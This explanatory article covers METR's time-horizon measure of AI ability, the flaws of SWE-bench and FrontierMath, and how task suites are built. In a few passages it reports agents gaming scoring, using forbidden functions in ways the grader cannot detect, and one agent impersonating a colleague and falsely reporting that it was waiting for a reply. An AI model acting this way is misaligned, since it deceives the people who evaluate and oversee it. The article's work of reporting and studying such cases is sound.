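# Measuring AI by task length: success rates on work that takes people minutes, hours or days

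## Why AI systems are measured by the length of the task

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, proposed the measure in March 2025. Most other tests of AI report the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a system solves.

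### A task, an agent and a grade

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes a small software task called munge_data. The task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. According to the paper, this takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

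A language model on its own only produces text. It could write a script for munge_data, but it could not open the example files or check whether the script runs. To do those things it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output and manages the model's memory. The scaffold also ends the run when it reaches a limit on time or on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model and scaffold together are called an agent. On munge_data, an agent might list the files, read three of them, write a script, run it, find that the dates are in the wrong order, fix that and submit. A scoring program then checks the submission.

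A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed rules for scoring. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, either on one task or across the whole set. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six runs at each task, so an agent that passes the task munge_data four times has a success rate of 67% on it. A 50% rate over many tasks could mean that the agent has even chances on every task, or that it always passes half of them and never passes the others. METR found something in between for OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate at that length therefore depends partly on chance within each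 task, but also in large part on which tasks happen to suit the model.

People who write about AI often contrast long tasks with "single-step" tests, a loose term that usually means one self-contained problem with one graded result, however many actions the agent takes. In that sense, munge_data is a single step even if an agent issues forty commands before it submits. METR's eight-hour tasks are single steps too, since the agent works alone and gets one grade at the end. Kwa and colleagues use the term more strictly, for questions that a developer settles within seconds, such as which of four files most likely contains a password. METR's method differs from an ordinary benchmark in that its tasks run from seconds to many hours, and METR reports success as a function of that length.

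### Three things that "length" can mean

Human completion time depends on the task and the people who do it, so it stays the same whichever AI system attempts the task. For munge_data, it is 56 minutes.

Counting steps is another way to measure task length, but the count is of little use unless the steps depend on one another. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could share the work and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail, similarly defines a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting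 dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes. Repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record of actions may only mean that the agent kept failing. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

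The remaining sense of length is the time or number of tokens the agent uses. This depends on the hardware, the company serving the model and the scaffold, and it can be very large even for easy work. Wang and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though readers often take it to mean how long the model can work before it breaks down. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and an agent running on it takes on a job that would take a software engineer 12 hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions, often producing a working program in one go and having less to look up. If the agent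 succeeds and is four times as fast as the engineer, it finishes in three hours. It fails on about half of such jobs, and a failed run might last ten minutes or continue until the time limit.

If a company serves the same model on hardware half as fast, every run takes twice as long, but the horizon does not change. So we can't infer anything about an agent's horizon just from knowing that it ran for 30 hours without stopping; we would have to know how long a person needs to produce the same work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. The example of the thousand mathematics problems shows why the labour must be serial.

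### Where percentages fall short

Researchers began measuring AI systems by task length because they could not draw a long trend line through benchmark scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog post on the METR study, explains why. Soon after a benchmark is published, models learn to solve nearly all of it. The benchmark is then saturated and can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Researchers write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with those on the old one. If a model scores 97% on the old test and 12% on the new one, the two scores don't show how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, with OpenAI's o1, a far more capable reasoning model. Any test easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability would be trivial for o1.

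Some benchmark designers test problems on the best models of the day and keep those that the models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. A low score on such a test reflects how the problems were chosen as well as the model's ability, and a comparison with people on the same problems is biased against the model.

A percentage also has no unit, so 80% on an exam does not translate into any amount of work. On a benchmark of 50 easy and 50 very hard problems, a model that improves steadily will sit near 50% for a long while and then climb quickly, purely because of the choice of problems. Some benchmarks also include impossible problems, which makes even the top of the scale meaningless. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, noted that in early 2025 models beat experts on most exam-style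 problems, yet could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR attributed this more to agents' difficulty in stringing actions together than to a lack of skill or knowledge for any single action. If that is right, a test made only of short problems will miss agents' main weakness.

### Human time as the unit

METR proposed rating each model by the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then available, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing tasks that take people that long. The best horizon had doubled about every seven months. Before METR made these measurements, Richard Ngo had suggested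 rating an AI system by the time span over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks, and Ajeya Cotra had used the effective length of tasks in forecasts of when AI would transform the economy. When the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, its title had become *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the added word "Software" describes its scope more accurately.

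Human time works as a unit for any task, from a multiple-choice question to a week's project, so GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can appear on one graph. The values also mean something to people who organise work. Kwa and colleagues describe ten minutes as roughly the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and one hour as about the shortest job that has economic value on its own. Because the scale is so wide, the measurements can also be rough. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the error would be about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). At seven months per doubling, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 23 months (METR says around two years).

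Measuring tasks by human time is useful only if that time is related to how often models succeed. In METR's data, the two were strongly related. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. This pattern does not hold for every set of tasks. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with model success. The METR researcher who wrote the note on limits says he still does not know why.

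A more basic objection is that minutes of human time are not evenly spaced units of AI ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which each extra unit always means the same increase in capability, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and that the relationship is close to a straight line outside that range. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply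 the horizon by ten. A 30-minute horizon still means what it did before, but a doubled horizon does not mean that the model became twice as capable.

The unit has still spread beyond METR. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses agents in its own research, reports the agents' success separately for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and those estimated to take four to eight.

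To arrive at a horizon and a trend, METR goes through five stages, each of which uses the results of those before it:

1. Researchers assemble tasks that range from seconds to many hours, each with instructions, starting files and an automatic scoring rule.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. Their successful times give each task its length, and where no reliable timing exists an expert estimates it.
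3. An agent attempts every task several times, and the researchers decide which runs count as successes, which includes a check for runs that gamed the scoring.
4. A curve, which the researchers fit to these results, gives the probability of success at each human completion time. The time at which it crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.
5. The researchers repeat this for models with different release dates and fit a trend through the best horizons, from which they calculate the doubling time.

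Tasks can take people any length of time, but every test set has a longest task, so the new measure has run into the same problem as older benchmarks. In March 2026 METR (2026) reported that its task suite was saturating and that results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Since May its results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

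## What SWE-bench and single-problem mathematics tests measure

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks that AI companies have used since 2024 as a standard measure of how well their models write software. FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems, the hardest at research level. Both are single-problem benchmarks, in which each problem comes fully specified and gets one grade, on the final patch or answer. Most of the tasks in the main version of SWE-bench would take an engineer less than an hour, while the hardest FrontierMath problems would probably take a mathematician days or weeks. So a task can be long in METR's sense and still lack much of what makes long projects hard.

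### One SWE-bench item from start to finish

SWE-bench makes each test item from an issue and its solution on GitHub, a website where programmers keep shared code. Each project on GitHub has its own repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue that describes it. A programmer with a solution submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge into the main code.

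OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` and pasted the code that triggered the error. The agent gets this report and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why the code uses a variable before it has a value, and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

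A scoring program then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. One of them, written by the programmer who fixed the real bug, gives `kernS` the expression from the report and checks that the correct formula comes out. That test failed on the old code and must pass on the new code. Other tests passed on the old code and must still pass, so an agent can't repair one function by breaking another. If all the tests pass, the agent has solved the item, and nobody reads the patch to check it.

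Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept only the 2,294 pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, but the original fixes change only about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right lines.

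In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items. It did not work as an agent, but wrote its patch in one pass from files that a search program had picked as relevant. In almost half of the items, the search missed every file that the real fix had changed, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. A SWE-bench score measures the model and its scaffold together. On an easier subset of 300 items, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI.

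### The Verified set and its time estimates

Some of the original items were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent could not see.

To remove flawed items from SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers on each. It dropped an item if any of the three reported a serious problem. The reviewers thought 38.3% of the issues were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. These and other problems eliminated 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining items as SWE-bench Verified, and the best score of its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one.

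The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. The table combines their estimates with the average size of the original fixes, which Brand and Denain report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025).

| Estimated time | Items | Share of the 500 | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
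| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

By these estimates, 455 of the 500 items (91%) take less than an hour, compared with 77.8% of the original set. OpenAI kept as many of the longer items as it could. Brand and Denain attribute the shortage of long items to the filters. A pull request that resolves one issue and comes with its own tests is usually a small, isolated repair, and reviewers who reject unclear descriptions also reject problems that an engineer would settle by asking around. They add that 87% of the items are bug fixes, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

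An agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench has mostly done tasks that take people a few minutes to an hour, in well-known public code, with clear instructions.

### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

In real projects, a maintainer decides whether a patch is good enough, and passing the tests is only part of that decision. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgments with test results. (PR is short for pull request, and "main" is the main version of the code.) METR had four active maintainers from three of the 12 SWE-bench repositories review 296 patches by AI agents for 95 Verified items. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second half of 2025. METR did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each patch.

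The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Review is partly a matter of taste, and on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being ready to merge. METR therefore took 68% as the ceiling and reported every model's result as a share of it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

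After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for inconsistency in their reviews, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Many of the rejected patches were turned down only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But some broke other parts of the code, and others did not solve the reported problem even though they had passed every test. Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality, while more of 3.7 Sonnet's failed the tests.

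METR cautions that the experiment does not compare AI with people on equal terms, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and the study covered one scaffold and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some choices favoured the agents. For example, METR told the maintainers not to object to patches that lacked their own tests.

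The gap seems real, because it appears in all three repositories. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### OpenAI's two audits

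The maintainer study found patches that passed when they should have failed. OpenAI looked for the opposite error, correct patches that failed. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines 138 Verified items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

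In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that the issue never mentioned. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy item describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

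The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit items that o3 had trouble with. It comes to 82 items, or about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited items may contain more. That is already well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before.

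Some models passed such items, and OpenAI thinks they did so from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some items, and Gemini did so when given only an item's identification number.

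Test designers call this contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test problems and often their answers. Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a six-point gain on Verified could reflect better programming, more memorization or both. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified results and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-bench Pro comes from the company Scale AI, and its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The tasks were designed to be longer and more realistic, but the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher found that 200 of these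 were broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but on the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. This is possible because not all flaws make a task harder. Some tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete work, a problem the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model can also guess an unstated requirement correctly.

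OpenAI traces the trouble to how these benchmarks are made. Programmers add tests to a pull request to confirm that one change works, not to distinguish every acceptable solution from every unacceptable one. The issue text also often leaves out things the people involved had already discussed. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks for the purpose, which costs far more than collecting items from GitHub.

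### Turning SWE-bench into a time horizon

Verified includes time estimates, so METR could check its own trend against it. Kwa and colleagues took published results for six models and gave each item a single length, the geometric mean of the ends of its time range (√(ab) for a range from a to b). Fifteen minutes to an hour becomes 30 minutes, and one to four hours becomes two hours. Items under 15 minutes count as 3.9 minutes, and the three longest items count as eight hours. They then fitted the same kind of curve as for their own tasks and used it to estimate each model's 50% horizon.

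Horizons on SWE-bench Verified also grew exponentially, but much faster than on METR's own tasks. In the nine months between Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024, the horizon on METR's tasks rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes, or about two and a half doublings. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 0.83 to 51 minutes, or about six doublings.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for the easiest items are too low. They had engineers do four items that reviewers had placed under 15 minutes, and these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes used to calculate the models' horizons. Two items from the range of one to four hours took between two and three hours, about as estimated. Weak models solve only the easiest items, so if the estimates for those items are too low, the weak models' horizons are too. The horizons of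 strong models would still be roughly right, so progress would look faster than it was. Six timed items are not much evidence, though, and the reviewers were estimating for an engineer who already knew the code.

The narrow range of task lengths is also a problem. Claude 3 Opus's horizon of 0.83 minutes is shorter than any item in the set, so the estimate relies entirely on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

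METR repeated the exercise with the maintainers' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests and about eight minutes when it means the maintainers' approval. For GPT-5, the figures are 39 minutes and two minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's main task suite. The exact values are not very reliable, for the reasons just given, but the differences are too large to ignore. Since the model is the same in each comparison, the differences come from the choice of tasks, time estimates, scaffold and pass criterion, so a time horizon can only be interpreted alongside the tasks and grading used to measure it.

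### FrontierMath: hard problems with one exact answer

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. More than 70 mathematicians helped develop it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models. Tiers 1 to 3 have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. The best models solved 2% of the problems when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, and 10–25% within months. Epoch AI then commissioned a harder level, Tier 4.

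One of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Tier 4 describes the work in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The organisers wanted problems that a professional would work on, or would give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. The answer had to be a single exact number with some 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. This rule makes a large benchmark feasible because a computer can compare two numbers instantly, whereas an expert might need days to check a long argument. A correct answer of that length is also very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

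Under this rule, a model gets full credit for the right number even if its reasoning has gaps, for example if it noticed a pattern in small cases and assumed that it continues. The checking also sometimes goes wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the organization found faults that affected the scores on two Tier 4 problems, including one fault in the grading program.

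*AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of these problems as "short-term research projects", which suggests they would take a person days or weeks. But this is a judgement by the people who set the problems. It is much weaker evidence than METR's stopwatch timings, so it can't support a time horizon for mathematics.

Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierMath keeps nearly all of its problems private. However, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, along with their solutions. *Thinking Machines* reports that this caused some controversy, and that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Only Epoch AI has access to the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI can see and 55% of those that it can't. The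 difference is not statistically significant, and it goes against the suspicion that access helped OpenAI's models.

### Tier 4 from 2025 to saturation

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 and expected that some of its problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In the following months, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a second run also solved six, and that the two runs together solved eight. Chance therefore plays a part at this level, and a model given several attempts will score higher than one given a single attempt.

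GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In May 2026, a system of cooperating agents called the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw them. But the system had no limit on tokens or model calls, and *AI co-mathematician* notes that this departs from the usual FrontierMath procedure. Some of its lead over earlier models may come from the extra computing.

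Epoch AI released a revised version of the benchmark in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new flagship model, reported a score of 98% and called the tier saturated. Because the problems had changed, this score is not exactly comparable with the 48% of four months earlier. Still, scores nearly reached the maximum within 14 months on a test that was meant to last for years, perhaps decades.

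If these problems take experts days or weeks, GPT-6 Astra does work that takes people longer than almost anything in METR's original suite. That does not mean the model can take over any project of that length. A mathematician who spends two weeks on a Tier 4 problem works from a statement that is complete on the first day and does not change. Nobody else acts on the problem in the meantime. A wrong approach wastes time but does no lasting damage, so the solver can start again. The solver also knows that an answer exists, because the problem's author has already found it.

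An engineer who spends two weeks moving a company's customer records to a new database has few of these advantages. Other people keep changing the records during the work, the instructions turn out to be incomplete, and a careless deletion on the third day may be impossible to undo on the tenth. Both jobs need a long chain of dependent steps, and an early mistake can spoil either result, but only the mathematician can always start over. An AI system benefits even more from being able to start over, since it can try many approaches in parallel and keep the best.

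### Problems that nobody had solved

Tier 4 problems have known answers. Epoch AI now also has a stricter test, which uses questions that are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so answers can be graded without anyone knowing the solution in advance.

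With a budget of $300 per Erdős problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, the best result of five systems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample and proved another, and each took 15 hours or more. Over many further attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, it solved five. The 3% score is far below the 98% on Tier 4 because human experts have already failed to solve these problems, a full formal proof takes more work than a numerical answer, and the budget is fixed.

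Much more famous problems have also been solved, or may have been. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. A computer can confirm that such code is consistent, but people still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem and does not rest on hidden assumptions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, published the same day.

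Two organisations that develop and use Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, did this within a day. They checked the proof with several independent programs and certified in a joint statement "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement at length. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but does not mention a broader result that Alpöge also claims, the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions.

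By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter of 26 November that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. The shorter version may be easier to understand.

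Other claims from the same autumn have weaker support. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Two months later, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully checked it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* more cautiously describes the result as a solution to part of the problem. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic has proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the P versus NP question in computer science, but he doesn't mention any outside check.

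These proofs show that human time is a poor unit of measurement at this end of the scale. People worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without settling it, so it has no human completion time. Yet, like a Tier 4 problem, it has a fixed statement and a result that a machine can check overnight.

Alpöge spent about six weeks with Claude and chose the general direction himself, although he says Claude went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. OpenAI's project reportedly used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million. These results also don't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems they solve and outsiders rarely learn how many others they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark for this reason. Every system gets the same 68 problems, the same budget and no human help.

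### What a high score is evidence for

A high score on SWE-bench Verified or Pro is good evidence that an agent can find the cause of a well-described fault in a large codebase and change the code so that the project's tests pass. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that saturating Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories without help. Given the OpenAI audits, this evidence applies best to well-known public projects, which models may partly remember. A company with private code will probably see weaker results. It will probably also have to send back many of the patches, though METR's estimate of one half comes from models released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025, and those models had no chance to revise their work.

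A high score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is evidence that a system can find the exact answer to a research-level question when an answer exists and the question is precise. It gives little indication of whether the system's written argument would satisfy a referee. A proof in Lean shows that the argument is valid, no matter who or what wrote it, provided that the theorem has been stated correctly. The Erdős set scores systems on such proofs. At $300 per problem, 66 of its 68 conjectures are still unsolved, so it can show improvements that Tier 4 no longer can.

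## Building a set of tasks that runs from seconds to days

A test can measure a model only if the model passes part of it and fails the rest. FrontierMath Tier 4 has become too easy for this, and the Erdős set is still nearly too hard. To put GPT-2 (2019) and the models of 2026 on one scale, METR needed some tasks short enough for GPT-2 to get right and others long enough that the best current models fail.

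The most useful tasks for measuring a model's time horizon are those close to its limit. If we take the steepness of the kind of curve METR fits as known, the information that one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.02 when p is 98%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the time on METR's 82 tasks of under four minutes. At that rate, all 82 together locate the model's horizon about as well as six tasks that it passes half the time.

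Opus 4.6 failed too few of METR's long tasks to provide much evidence for an upper limit on its time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated the horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

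### The three parts of the first suite

METR's first suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks from three collections, which Kwa and colleagues describe in their paper.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person needs | What the agent gets | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | One short question | The correct answer |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Instructions, files and a command line | A score at or above the task's threshold |
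| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | A machine-learning problem and a score to improve | A score that matches the average of people who worked about 8 hours |

METR wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) because the other two collections were too hard for the earliest models. GPT-3 failed every task in them, and METR entered zeros for GPT-2 without running it, because it could not hold enough text to work in the scaffold. One SWAA task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Others are to choose which team should look into an alert, or to fill in a missing word of code. The model gets a few worked examples and answers in text, without tools.

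Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 questions for SWAA before running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person got wrong. A model can get a four-way choice right a quarter of the time by guessing, and the fitted curve does not account for this. The problem affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kwa and colleagues consider the effect on their results negligible.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its easiest tasks are simple Wikipedia look-ups. In a nine-minute task called oxdna_simple, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to write code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs about 30 times faster and keeps all its functions.

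The instructions for an HCAST task run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and usually come with code, data or documentation. A scoring program gives each result a number from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR sets a threshold for success, which is also the target it gives to the people it times. METR also had someone complete each task at least once to make sure the instructions were sufficient.

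The RE-Bench tasks are research problems with no natural end point. In one, the agent writes graphics-processor code that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs, and the score depends on how fast the code runs, which someone could always improve a little. METR therefore gave each person eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours. In another task, models sometimes use forbidden functions in a roundabout way that the automatic scoring program can't detect, although METR found that this did not change its results much.

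The three collections contain few tasks that take between 15 seconds and four minutes. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds, most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, and success rates drop abruptly from SWAA to HCAST. According to Lee, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a horizon of about 30 seconds. This value falls within the range where there are few tasks, so it depends more on the shape of the curve than on tasks of that length.

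### Families of tasks, and keeping them secret

Many tasks are variations of one another. For example, one HCAST task is to construct a 3×3 crossword and another is to construct a 5×5 one. A model that succeeds at the first is more likely than average to succeed at the second. METR calls a group of similar tasks a task family. The 97 HCAST tasks in the first suite belong to 46 families.

If every task counted equally, a family of twenty similar tasks, such as crosswords, would have too much influence on the overall result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task counts for a third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting all nine in full and treating them as one.

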